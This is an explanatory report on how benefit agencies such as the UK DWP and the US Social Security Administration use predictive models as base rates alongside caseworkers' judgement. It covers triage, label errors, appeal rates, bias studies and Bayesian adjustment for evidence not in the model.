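# Combining algorithmic base rates with human judgement in public benefit decisions

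## What do these models predict, and who makes the decision?

Public benefits agencies decide individual claims for disability payments, unemployment support, help with rent and similar services. An official usually makes the decision. This report uses "caseworker" for all such officials, including those with titles such as examiner, adjudicator or analyst. Many agencies now also use statistical models, built from their own records, to estimate how often similar cases had a given result, such as approval. The caseworker weighs this estimate against contextual information, which is any relevant information the model does not take as input, such as a specialist's letter, a regulation that changed in the spring or a factory that closed last month.

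These models draw on an old idea in statistics, that a person judging a case should start from the base rate and adjust it only as far as the facts of the case justify. The base rate is the share of past cases in a stated group that had a given result. Applying this idea in benefit offices is complicated because agencies differ in which result they have the model estimate and in how much they let the estimate determine the decision.

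### One claim, from application to appeal

In an invented example, a 54-year-old former warehouse worker with a chronic back condition applies for a disability benefit. She fills in a form about her health, her work history and what she can manage in a day. The agency gathers evidence, mostly records from her doctor and perhaps a report from an assessor it pays. A caseworker compares the evidence with the legal criteria, approves or refuses the claim, and sends her the decision with reasons. If the caseworker refuses the claim, she can ask the agency to reconsider, and then appeal to a tribunal or judge outside the agency, who may hear her in person and see evidence the caseworker didn't have.

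The model's estimate reaches the caseworker as a score, either a percentage or a rank such as 1 to 20. The agency can use the score at almost any stage of a claim. On the day someone applies, it can determine whether their file goes into a fast or slow queue. While the evidence comes in, it can determine whether the agency pays for a second medical report. The caseworker may see it on screen when deciding the claim, or the agency may use it to select the claim for a check two years after approval. Appeal bodies generally look at the evidence afresh, but the file they work from depends on the earlier steps, and it will not include a report that nobody ordered.

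Suppose the score in her case appears at the moment of decision. The model uses her age, diagnosis, last occupation and length of work history, but not the text of the medical letters. The caseworker's screen shows that officials approved 60% of similar past claims. This example, including the 60% figure, is invented and isn't based on any real agency's model.

### What kind of number the 60% is

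The 60% is a predicted rate, which is a model's estimate of how often cases like this one had the result in question. It is in effect a base rate for a narrow group. If the agency approves 45% of all disability claims, the base rate for all claims is 45%, while the model's 60% is based on claims that share the claimant's age, diagnosis and work history. The group of past cases used to calculate a rate is its reference class. A different reference class can give a different rate for the same woman, even if the arithmetic is correct.

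Universal Credit, the UK's main means-tested benefit for people of working age, provides a real example of a base rate. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs it, checks existing claims through a programme called Targeted Case Review. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. The reference class for this rate is the claims DWP reviewed, and the rate can't be assumed to hold for all Universal Credit claims because the programme targets those "at risk of being incorrect", in the words of a ministerial answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

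For its annual statistics, *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, DWP instead samples claims and checks whether each award is right. The headline figure is a share of money rather than of claims. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts Universal Credit overpayments at 8.5% of spending on the benefit in 2025-26. The 20% and the 8.5% measure different quantities, so the gap between them does not show that things have improved or that either figure is wrong.

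A model is calibrated when its scores match actual approval rates. If it is calibrated, officials approve about 600 of every 1,000 claims that score 60%, as the warehouse worker's did. Calibration is useful but limited, because a model that gave every applicant the overall base rate of 45% would be perfectly calibrated and still couldn't distinguish one claim from another.

### Triage, recommendation and automatic decision

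Triage means using a score to set the order or depth of review, without deciding the case. For example, the US Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determination model picks out likely approvals for faster handling. Since 2021, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has also used a triage model to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people still waiting for their first regular payment, by risk of fraud. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), high-scoring requests go to an official, mixed with requests from a randomised control group. The official reviews the available evidence and approves or declines each request, without seeing the risk rating or any sign that a model made the referral.

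DWP reports that the model is around three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests. The absolute numbers are small. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes a letter in which the department's most senior official reports that staff rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, which saved less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25 alone.

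DWP describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" in this system, which is fair for flagged requests. Requests that no fraud control flags are paid without a human decision, and DWP's own comparison of payment times refers to these advances as "approved automatically". Flagged requests that an official then approves take a median of one day longer. The same score therefore helps both to select risky-looking requests for review and to let the rest through without one.

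A recommendation uses the score, or a rule based on it, to propose an outcome that the caseworker accepts or rejects. A decision that departs from the proposal is an override. The 60% estimate for the warehouse worker's claim is not a recommendation until someone adds a rule. If the agency sets the software to display "approve" at 50% and above, refusing the claim is an override, but if it sets the threshold at 70%, approving the claim is. The estimate is the same in both cases, so which caseworkers appear to be overriding the software depends on the agency's threshold, which is a policy choice rather than a statistical one.

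An automatic decision takes effect without anyone looking at the file. Benefit agencies already automate a great deal, mostly without prediction. Employers report wages to the UK tax authority through the payroll system, and Universal Credit payments adjust to those reports with almost no human involvement. Sir Peter Schofield, DWP's permanent secretary, told MPs that this is possible because the legal definition of earnings in Universal Credit follows the payroll data directly (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). He said overpayments on employees' wages are virtually zero. For other benefits and other facts, the data is "only an indication", and a person has to check.

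Schofield's colleague Neil Couling gave the committee an example at the opposite extreme. Two people who live together as a couple get less than two single claimants, but no dataset proves that two people are living as a couple. Couling recalled visiting homes decades ago, when officials would ask whether the occupants shared a salt and pepper pot. A model could produce a predicted rate for "living together", but it would be an estimate of how such cases usually turn out. Automating decisions based on that estimate is a much bigger step than automating them based on the payroll feed, which directly measures what the legal rule depends on.

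### Past decisions and later events

A model can predict what officials decide in cases like this one, or what happens to people afterwards. The warehouse worker's 60% is the first kind of prediction, because approvals are officials' decisions. A model that estimates whether a newly unemployed person will still be out of work in a year makes the second kind, since that outcome does not depend on what any official thought likely.

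Past decisions are an imperfect record of who qualified. According to the National Audit Office's 2026 report, DWP estimates that official error, meaning mistakes by the authorities, caused £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments in 2025-26. A further £3.7 billion went unpaid because claimants did not report something that would have raised their award. These cases are all recorded as ordinary decisions, so a model trained on the records cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

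Errors of this kind can also go in the same direction for years. Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after a disabled person, stops if the carer earns above a limit. The law lets officials average out earnings that fluctuate irregularly. As Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee, DWP's guidance from 2015 onwards left out that discretion, and the mistake affected about 26,000 people. DWP expected to review up to 200,000 cases to find them. A model trained on that decade of decisions could have been very well calibrated, but for those carers it would have predicted decisions based on DWP's misreading of the law.

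The labels can also be disputed. When a claimant fails to declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018-19 that this is official error, because DWP pays the other benefit itself and already holds the information. A model that predicted "claimant error" from these records would reproduce DWP's disputed classification.

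The advances model is checked, as well as trained, against officials' decisions. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official went on to refuse payment. It helps that the official cannot see the model's score and so cannot simply agree with it. The model referred people in some age groups more often than the comparison group of 35 to 44-year-olds, and by DWP's measure those extra referrals were less often correct. This would be expected if scores run too high for those groups, which can happen even when a model is well calibrated across claimants as a whole. DWP said it would retrain the model.

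### Entitlements and rationed services

The warehouse worker has applied for an entitlement, a benefit that everyone who meets the criteria has a legal right to receive. Approving her does not prevent anyone else from being approved. If every applicant in a given month met the criteria, the right approval rate for that month would be 100%, whatever it was the year before. The 60% can therefore be evidence about whether she meets the criteria, or a guide to how much of a caseworker's time her file needs, but it cannot itself be a reason to approve or refuse her.

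An agency can legitimately use predicted rates to ration a service. Suppose an employment office has 300 places on an intensive training course and 1,000 people who want one. Even if all of them are eligible, 700 will go without, so the office needs a way to choose. It might give places to those most likely to stay unemployed without the course, or to those whose chances the course would improve most, who may well be different people. Either way, the score ranks applicants against one another, whereas deciding the disability claim means comparing one person with a legal standard.

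Rationing and entitlement mix in practice, because staff time is scarce even when the benefit is not. DWP cannot review every Universal Credit claim every year, so it has to ration reviews within a system of entitlements, although most people would rather not be chosen for one.

Much of the best evidence on how caseworkers handle scores comes from two neighbouring fields. In child-protection screening, a worker takes a report of possible abuse or neglect and decides whether to send an investigator. In job-seeker profiling, an employment service estimates who is likely to stay out of work and uses the estimate to target its help. Some agencies in these fields showed workers the scores, recorded both the score and the decision, and let researchers study the records. Benefit agencies have disclosed less. Trendall found that DWP's public transparency record for the advances model withholds detail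 in 17 fields. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) also examined all 409 systems in the Canadian government's AI register and concluded that the register systematically obscures the human discretion needed to run them. We therefore have to rely on the neighbouring fields, with care. Their findings about how people react to a score plausibly apply to benefits, but their findings about whether workers were right to override it apply much less well, because a screener is predicting future harm and an employment adviser is allocating limited help, while a benefit caseworker is supposed to apply criteria to facts that mostly exist already. A policy of siding with the model may therefore produce good forecasts and still deny someone money they are legally entitled to.

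### The Universal Credit review test

DWP is testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published on 19 November. The article also reported that researchers had warned the model could disadvantage some claimants. If it goes ahead, the model would triage claims on a large scale, because Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the review programme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

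The official record gives background to the test but does not describe it. In October 2025 the National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use at DWP and four in development and testing. Tech Monitor, covering an earlier committee session, reported that the department's AI system for case reviews would use details from historical cases to identify fraud, and that officials admitted it contained bias. On 22 October 2026, four weeks before the press report, a minister told the UK Parliament that DWP does not use AI or machine-learning models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

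The two statements can both be true. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct, which is not the same as investigating a suspected fraud, and the word "directly" does not rule out a model that sends a claim to an official who then refers it on. But the MP had asked how many claims models had referred, what proportion officials upheld, and how both figures varied by protected characteristics such as age and race. An outsider would need those numbers to judge the test, and the answer contained none of them. MPs were already concerned about bias, and The Stack quotes their earlier warning about machine learning "taking on human biases when it is trained on historical data".

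In 2024-25, about 20% of reviews found something wrong with the claim, which gives a rough baseline for judging the model. Doubling that rate would be a good result, but the model would still send three correct claims to review for every two incorrect ones.

Reviews can harm the people who undergo them. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim DWP reviewed three times in little over two years, twice without leaving the six-month gap it is supposed to leave. DWP knew of her history of suicidal thoughts, and her doctor had warned it about the effect of the reviews. An independent examiner has upheld two of her complaints, one about wrong advice and one about ignored requests for support, and DWP has apologised. This is one person's case, and there is no indication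 that a model selected her. But much of the distress she describes came from being selected at all, which is evidence that triage can cause harm even when a person makes the decision afterwards.

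## What does a historical approval rate say about one claim?

The 60% on the caseworker's screen is the share of similar past claims that officials approved, and some of their approvals and refusals were probably wrong. But the caseworker has to decide whether the warehouse worker meets the legal criteria. How much the approval rate helps with that depends on how often officials erred, which stage of the process the rate covers, who made the decisions, and which past claims count as similar to the worker's.

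### Approved is not the same as entitled

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 earlier claimants looked like her to the model and that 700 of them met the criteria. Officials wrongly refused 130 of the 700 and wrongly approved 30 of the other 300. That makes 570 + 30 = 600 approvals, so the model reports 60% for a group in which 70% were entitled. The general relation is:

share approved = (share entitled × approval rate among the entitled) + (share not entitled × approval rate among the rest)

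Here the overall approval rate is 0.70 × 0.814 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.60. The agency's decision records supply only this total. Calculating the share entitled from it also requires the two separate approval rates, 0.814 and 0.10, which can't be found without knowing which decisions were mistakes. Collecting more claims doesn't help, because even with ten million the model would estimate the 60% very precisely and still be ten points below the share entitled.

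Model builders call the recorded result of each past case its label, and they train the model to reproduce these labels. Training therefore treats a wrong refusal as a correct answer. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If the 130 wrong refusals fell at random, the scores would be too low, but the model would still tend to rank stronger claims above weaker ones. If officials tended to wrongly refuse people who listed only one doctor on the form, the model would predict refusal for such people, and it would be right about what officials do. The Carer's Allowance errors followed a pattern, because officials used faulty guidance for years.

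Agencies can estimate their error rates by having a second official check a sample of decisions, but this takes staff away from new claims. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Social Security Administration cut back two of its five kinds of quality review for appeal hearings in 2016 because it moved the staff to help speed up claims. The agency spent at least $11 million on the five kinds of review that year but had not systematically evaluated them.

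### First decision or final decision

Appeals correct some mistakes, so an approval rate can change a great deal depending on whether it includes appeal decisions. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs two large disability programs: Disability Insurance, for people with a sufficient work record, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for people with low income and few assets. State agencies make the first medical decision for both. A claimant they refuse can ask the same agency to reconsider, then request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and then appeal to a review council and the federal courts.

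*Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (Meseguer 2013) reports outcomes for workers who applied only for Disability Insurance between 1997 and 2004. Out of every 1,000 claims, officials approved 450 at the first decision and refused 550. About 345 of the refused claimants asked for a reconsideration, and 50 of them won approval. About 250 then went on to a hearing or beyond, and 196 of them won. The approval rate was therefore 45% at the first decision and 70% after appeals.

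About 45% of the claims that were first refused were eventually approved. A model trained on first decisions would treat all of them as refusals.

This doesn't make 70% the true rate of entitlement. Meseguer lists several reasons why judges reverse so many refusals, and only some of them imply that the first official was wrong. Many conditions get worse while people wait, so a refusal could have been correct when it was made. Claimants can add medical evidence at each stage, and they are much more likely to have a lawyer at hearings. The rules also group claimants into age bands, with thresholds at 50, 55 and 60, so if the warehouse worker applied in the US at 54, she might be in a different band by the time a judge heard her case. The people who persist may also be those with the strongest claims. About 250 of every 1,000 claimants took a refusal and stopped before the hearing stage, and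 nobody knows how many of them a judge would have approved.

More recent claims show the same gap. The figures below come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* and describe workers who applied for Disability Insurance in 2019.

| What the rate counts | Share approved |
|---|---|
| First medical decisions, all workers | 34.1% |
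| First medical decisions, Disability Insurance claim only | 41.8% |
| First medical decisions, joint claim with SSI | 24.2% |
| Medical decisions after appeals | 51.0% |
| All applications, including those refused on non-medical grounds | 31.7% |

The last row is low because officials refused about 762,000 of the 2.03 million applications before considering the medical question, most often because the applicant lacked enough recent work. A model that combined those refusals with medical ones would partly be predicting work histories.

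The newest figures are harder to interpret because appeals take years. Among workers who filed in 2023, officials approved 34.5% at the first decision, almost the same as for 2019. The rate after appeals was 45.6% when the Social Security Administration (SSA) compiled the report, but about 187,000 of those applications were still pending, so the apparent fall from 51.0% may largely disappear. For SSI, SSA's *SSI Annual Statistical Report, 2025* also covers 2024 claims. Officials approved 36.4% of these at the first medical decision, and the rate including appeals was 45.6% in mid-2025, with about 167,000 applications still pending.

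Approval rates at hearings have changed more than those for first decisions. NOSSCR's *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), a bulletin from an association of claimants' representatives, reports that judges allowed 51% of cases in 2024, up from 45% in 2023, while rates at the two earlier stages were relatively steady. *What Are My Chances of Winning a Social Security Disability Appeal?*, from the legal information site DisabilitySecrets, cites SSA data for 2025 and puts the national rate at about 58%. The two sources may count differently, since judges dismiss some appeals without ruling on the disability, and leaving out dismissals raises the rate.

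### The same claim before different judges

GAO also estimated how much the result of an appeal depends on the judge. It built a statistical model of hearing decisions on adults from 2007 to 2015, holding constant the claimant's impairment and age, the hearing office, local unemployment and other factors. For a typical claim, meaning one that was average on everything else, the estimated approval rate varied by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the generous end of the range (the 95th percentile) and one near the strict end (the 5th).

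SSA generally assigns cases to judges in rotation within an area, which makes it less likely that the strict judges received weaker claims. The agency told GAO that this much variation was unsurprising given the complexity of appeals and the discretion judges have. The spread narrowed by five points over the period, which officials credited to training and quality checks.

Discretion has also become more important. Some claims succeed because the condition matches an official list of impairments. For many others, the decision depends on whether the person could still do their old job or some other job, which takes more judgement. The share of decisions made at these two steps, the last in the legal test, rose from 29% in 2000 to 49% in 2014.

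A 60% rate can therefore describe two different situations. In one, every judge would approve about 60% of claims with these features, because the files differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture. In the other, half the judges would approve 83% of them and the other half 37%, a 46-point gap with the same average. In the first situation, the uncertainty comes from missing information about the claimant, and a medical report might resolve it. In the second, much of the uncertainty is about which judge will hear the claim, which isn't supposed to affect a claimant's entitlement. Adding the judge's name to the inputs would help the model predict approvals but wouldn't help it identify who qualifies.

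Claimants without a representative, such as a lawyer or family member, are also more likely to be refused, although lacking one is not a legal ground for refusal. GAO found that judges approved claimants with a representative at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Representatives may win cases by finding evidence, but as Meseguer notes, lawyers probably also choose the clients most likely to win.

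Approval rates also vary by state. DisabilitySecrets reports that in 2025 judges in Hawaii, Maryland, North Carolina, Oklahoma and Oregon approved over 65% of appeals, while those in Kansas and Arkansas approved fewer than half. These are raw rates, so differences in the claims may explain part of the gap. Meseguer describes wide variation between states at earlier stages as well, although SSA's guidelines are the same everywhere. GAO's 46-point figure covers only judges, so it can't be applied to the state examiners who make first decisions.

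### Which past claims count as similar

Every claim belongs to many possible reference classes, and philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem. In the table above, the warehouse worker's reference class would have a first-decision approval rate of 41.8% if she applied for Disability Insurance alone, but 24.2% if her savings were low enough for her to claim SSI as well. Yet the medical criteria for adults are the same in both programmes. Joint claimants may on average have weaker medical evidence or different conditions, so the lower rate may well help forecast the decision, but having little money has no bearing on whether her back prevents her from working.

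Other differences between groups do follow from the law. In the 2024 cohort, officials approved 56.4% of children's SSI claims at the first decision, compared with 30.7% for adults aged 18 to 64. The law defines disability separately for children, so the adult rate doesn't apply to a child's claim.

Diagnosis is a more promising basis for comparison. Meseguer sorted claimants into 181 diagnosis codes and found that diagnosis explained a substantial part of the variation in first decisions. Diagnoses with high expected approval at the first decision also tended to have high expected approval after appeal. A model trained on first decisions might therefore rank conditions in roughly the right order while underestimating the final approval rate for every one of them. Such a model could still help an agency decide which claims to look at first, but a caseworker who took its percentages literally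 could underestimate a claimant's chance of eventual approval. The ranking is also little help in comparing two people with the same diagnosis.

Narrowing the group further makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer cases to count. The usual margin of error for a rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of past claims. For a 60% rate based on 2,500 claims, that is about 2 percentage points either way. If only 25 past claimants were 54-year-old warehouse workers with the same back condition and length of service, it would be about 19 points. A predictive model addresses this by also using data from claims that are similar in some respects but not others. Its designers still have to choose which features it can use, and therefore which similarities count.

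### How the Quick Disability Determination model works

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has used past decisions in this way for almost two decades. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) dates the first trial of SSA's Quick Disability Determination model to August 2006, in the Boston region, and national use to February 2008. SSA's *Amendments to the Quick Disability Determination Process* (2007) describes the process as a "workload triaging tool".

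The model identifies claims that officials will very probably approve and for which medical evidence is readily available. Availability matters because even a strong claim is poorly suited to a fast queue if it needs months of hospital records. In an inventory of its AI systems, the Social Security Administration (2024) says the scores are based on historical data from application forms that millions of people completed.

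The software scores a claim when a local office transfers the electronic file to the state agency, so the score depends on how fully someone has filled in the form. The Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), a set of instructions for those offices, tells staff to enter the claimant's own words and to be careful with abbreviations, because the software needs complete information about impairments, doctors, tests and medication. Two people with the same heart disease could get different scores if one lists a cardiologist, three drugs and an echocardiogram and the other writes "bad heart". Claims that exist entirely on paper don't get a score.

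A flag doesn't correspond to any fixed probability of approval, because SSA also sets a target for how many claims to flag. The target was 3.8% in 2009 and rose in steps to 6.5% by 2015. In fiscal year 2020, the model flagged 7.1% of cases, about 148,000 of 2.1 million. SSA acknowledged in its 2007 rule that raising the share would bring in claims that had weaker indicators and were harder to decide.

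Flagged claims go within one working day to an examiner with experience of priority cases, who applies the same legal standard as in any other case. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007) regulation requires the examiner to decide on the evidence in the file. If the examiner can't approve the claim in full, or can't resolve a disagreement with the medical consultant, the claim goes back to the ordinary procedure. The fast route therefore can't end in refusal, so a mistaken flag mostly wastes some of the agency's time.

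A missed claim is harder to put right. During the 2007 consultation, someone suggested letting experienced examiners send claims down the fast route on their own judgement, but the Social Security Administration declined. Its *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes* (2023) still doesn't allow anyone to add a flag the model didn't give, though designated staff can remove or restore one. There are other fast routes, such as Compassionate Allowances, which covers a list of very serious conditions and lets staff add claims by hand. But someone with a strong claim and an unlisted condition may have no quick way through.

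### What happens to the claims it does not flag

More than nine in ten claims are not flagged. The state agency may hold these claims until an examiner is free, and then decides them under the same standard as flagged claims. In fiscal 2020, the median processing time was 100 days for unflagged claims and 13 days for flagged ones, although about a quarter of flagged claims took more than a month. According to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), first decisions now arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025.

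The absence of a flag is very weak evidence against a claim. Officials approve about 34% of workers' claims at the first decision, and the model flagged 6.3% of adult cases in 2020. Even if examiners had approved every flagged claim, they would still have approved about 30% of the rest, and roughly four in five approvals would have come from claims with no flag. These estimates are approximate because the two figures cover slightly different groups.

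Death records, which don't depend on officials' opinions, provide good evidence that the model finds very sick people. Koudou and Dely followed adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and eventually won approval. Among those the model flagged, 32.1% died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of those it didn't flag. These figures don't show whether the model is equally good at finding seriously ill people in every group.

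### The 2023 bias study

The Social Security Administration (SSA) commissioned Abt Associates, a research firm, to investigate possible bias in its Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) model, and the study ended in fiscal 2023. According to the agency's summary, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project*, Abt used SSA's records and outside data to look for signs of bias by race, ethnicity, sex, age and medical condition. It first checked whether the model flagged some groups more often than others, and then examined possible explanations for the differences it found.

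Flag rates can differ between groups without the model being biased. In fiscal 2020 the model flagged 11.6% of children's cases and 6.3% of adults', but the legal definition of disability differs for children, and a larger share of them may have had serious conditions that were easy to document. A more telling comparison is the share of each group's quickly approved claims that the model had flagged. Because officials approved all of these claims quickly, a gap can't come simply from their approving one group more often than another.

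That comparison has a weakness of its own, because the quick approvals are past decisions too. Anyone whom officials wrongly refused is missing from them, and so is anyone who waited a long time for an approval that could have been quick. A flag also speeds a claim up, so some claims may count as quick partly because the model picked them out. (The same loop can affect a model's later training data.)

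Differences in diagnosis could produce such a gap. Suppose a model gave a lot of weight to the names of cancers and cancer drugs. If fewer of the strong claims from one racial group involved cancer, the model would identify fewer of that group's strong claims, even without using race. The forms could also contribute, since people who have seen fewer specialists have fewer tests and treatments to list. Neither explanation would make the gap harmless, because the people affected would have claims just as suitable for the fast route.

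Abt could not determine whether the differences it observed reflected bias. According to the Social Security Administration, Abt nevertheless concluded that the process does not cause them, because it starts from a completed application. That doesn't follow. Applications may well differ before they reach the model, but the model's weights and cut-off determine how much those differences affect the outcome. A model that weighted other details might narrow the observed differences using the same forms.

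Older evidence suggests that the decisions used to train a model also need scrutiny. In 1992, GAO's *Social Security* found that officials allowed a lower share of Black applicants than of White ones. Factors other than race, mainly less severe impairments and demographic characteristics, explained 80% of the difference in first decisions, except among young SSI applicants. The differences in judges' appeal decisions were larger and harder to explain. Training a model on final decisions instead of first ones would therefore correct some wrong refusals in the training data, but it could also add more of a disparity that GAO couldn't explain.

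The Social Security Administration (SSA) still uses the model and, according to its project page, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, continues to refine it to reflect recent applicants. In March 2026, after an Inspector General's audit of priority cases, SSA's *Updated Instructions and Reminders for Expedited Development and Processing of Priority Cases* told state agencies to assign flagged claims and start work on them within one working day. A faster start helps only the people the model flags. Abt had given SSA several options for addressing the differences it found, but neither document mentions adopting any of them. SSA would have to repeat Abt's analysis on the current model to find out whether those differences have narrowed.

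## How far should facts about the case move the predicted rate?

The warehouse worker's file contains a specialist's letter, which the model didn't use to produce her 60% figure. How far the letter should move that figure depends on how strongly such letters are associated with approval, and on whether the model's inputs already include some of the same information in another form.

### Professor Glotz's broken leg

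Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1940s. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with statistical formulas, gave the best-known example. A fictional Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the predicted chance that he will go to nearly zero. Recht (2025), who retells the example in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that Meehl accepted that experts can spot such facts. Meehl insisted only that someone count how often the experts' exceptions turn out to be right.

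Some of Meehl's contemporaries rejected group rates altogether. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a young offender from a group in which 80% reoffend does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he will either reoffend or not, and the causes lie in his own life. Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist, argued the opposite about medicine: if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be as useless as the statistician's tables. Allport's point partly applies to the warehouse worker, since her back either meets the criteria today or it doesn't. But the caseworker doesn't yet know which, so 60% is a reasonable starting point until the evidence in the file improves on it.

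Experts have rarely predicted better than formulas. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job, and added up the points. Two prison psychiatrists also sorted the men, and they could answer "uncertain", which the formula could not. The formula still did at least as well as either psychiatrist. It was right about 86% of the men it expected to succeed on parole, while the psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of theirs. For the men expected to fail, the formula was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%.

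Recht also reports two later reviews comparing the accuracy of formulas and experts. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were about equally accurate in 48%, and experts were clearly more accurate in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) covered 48 predictions. The formula did better in 52% of them and the expert in 10%.

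Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition. Suppose 1,000 past claims share the warehouse worker's age, diagnosis, occupation and work history, and officials approved 600 of them. Someone who has only those four facts can't tell the claims apart, so they do best by predicting approval every time, which is right 600 times. Someone who goes by instinct, and predicts approval for 600 claims and refusal for 400, will be right about 520 times. When people and formulas have the same information and are judged by how often they are right, counting past cases is nearly impossible to beat.

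Recht's argument depends on the future resembling the past and on the caseworker and the model having the same information. A caseworker who has read the letter has more information than the model. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a caseworker who second-guesses how the model weighs the claimant's age and work history, but a much weaker reason to ignore the letter.

### Why exceptions are expensive

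People tend to see too many exceptions, though some are real. If most of the exceptions experts make were sound, experts would beat formulas more often than they do, although inconsistency from case to case probably explains part of their poor record.

Bad exceptions to a rule can cancel out the gains from good ones. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 900 of 1,000 Fridays. The rule "he will go" is right 900 times. An observer who sees that he has a broken leg on five Fridays, and correctly predicts that he will stay at home, gains five correct predictions. Suppose the observer also predicts that he will stay at home on 50 other Fridays, because it is raining or he looks tired. If these things make no difference to him, he will still go on about 45 of them. The observer then loses 45 correct predictions, gains five by luck, and ends up with about 865.

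Groundless exceptions lose more correct predictions the further the starting rate is from 50%. In the Glotz example, they lose 80 for every 100 exceptions. In a group where officials approve 60% of claims, groundlessly switching the prediction to refusal loses only 20 per 100. Caseworkers can therefore look harder for exceptions when the rate is near the middle of the range than when it is near 0% or 100%, where a fact needs to be about as decisive as a broken leg to justify an exception.

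### Three tests for a proposed exception

The broken leg is a good exception because the record of past Fridays did not include it, nothing in that record hinted at it, and it keeps Glotz from getting to the cinema. A caseworker can put the same questions to any fact in a file:

- Does the model lack this fact?
- Do the model's other inputs also fail to reflect it?
- Does it bear on the outcome?

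If the model predicts a rate of 60% for a woman of 54 who has done heavy work all her life, her age and occupation are no reason for a caseworker to raise it, because the model already uses both.

Facts that the model has only indirectly are harder to recognise. Suppose the specialist's letter confirms only that she has a chronic back condition. The model doesn't use the letter, but it uses the diagnosis, so the 60% already reflects what the letter establishes. Raising the figure would be double counting, which means adjusting a predicted rate for a fact it already reflects. A letter would justify an adjustment only for what it adds beyond the diagnosis, such as a scan result or a measurement of how far she can bend.

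Other facts are missing from the model's data but irrelevant. For example, she may have been short-tempered on the phone, but that has no bearing on her back.

Whether a fact bears on the outcome also depends on which outcome the caseworker has in mind. Having a lawyer helps to predict what a judge will do, but a caseworker who is applying the criteria should leave it out. (A change that affects every claim at once, such as a new regulation, is a matter for the model's figures as a whole and not for one file.)

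### From 60% to 86%

Suppose the letter passes all three tests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the size of the adjustment. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among approved claims than among refused ones. If letters like hers appear in 40% of approved claims for back conditions and 10% of refused ones, the likelihood ratio is 4. A rate of 60% means odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The new odds are 1.5 × 4 = 6, or six approvals for every refusal, which is a rate of 6/7, about 86%.

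Counting claims gives the same answer. Of 1,000 similar claims, officials approved 600, and 240 of those had such a letter. They refused the other 400, and 40 of those had one. So 280 claims had a letter, and officials approved 240 of them, or 86%.

The other 720 claims, which had no letter, split evenly into 360 approvals and 360 refusals, so the approval rate for claimants without a letter is 50%. A caseworker who raises the predicted rate for people with letters therefore has to lower it for people without them, so that the adjusted rates still average 60% across all 1,000 claims. If nearly all of a caseworker's adjustments go in one direction, either the model's scores are generally too high or too low, or the caseworker is noticing only one kind of evidence. When a disability claim has no letter, the caseworker often has reason to request one.

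The number of percentage points a fact should move the predicted rate depends on the starting rate. A letter with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the rate from 20% to 50% for one claim, but only from 90% to 97% for another.

The weak point is that caseworkers rarely know the likelihood ratio. They may remember a striking letter in an approved case and forget the refused claims that had one too. An agency could estimate the ratio by counting how often such letters appear in old approved and refused files. With 100 files of each kind and the same 40% and 10%, the usual 95% range for the ratio would run from about 2 to about 7.5, which puts the warehouse worker's predicted rate between 76% and 92%. That range is wide, but it rules out leaving her rate at 60%.

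A ratio from old files also carries over any errors in the old decisions. If officials habitually discounted letters from one group of clinics, those letters would have a ratio near 1 even if they were accurate.

### When the score already reflects part of the letter

The 86% rests on the assumption that the model's inputs are unrelated to the letter, which may well be wrong. People who have seen a specialist tend to have a more precise diagnosis on their form, such as "spinal stenosis" rather than "back pain", and the model uses the diagnosis. In that case, the 60% already partly accounts for their having seen a specialist.

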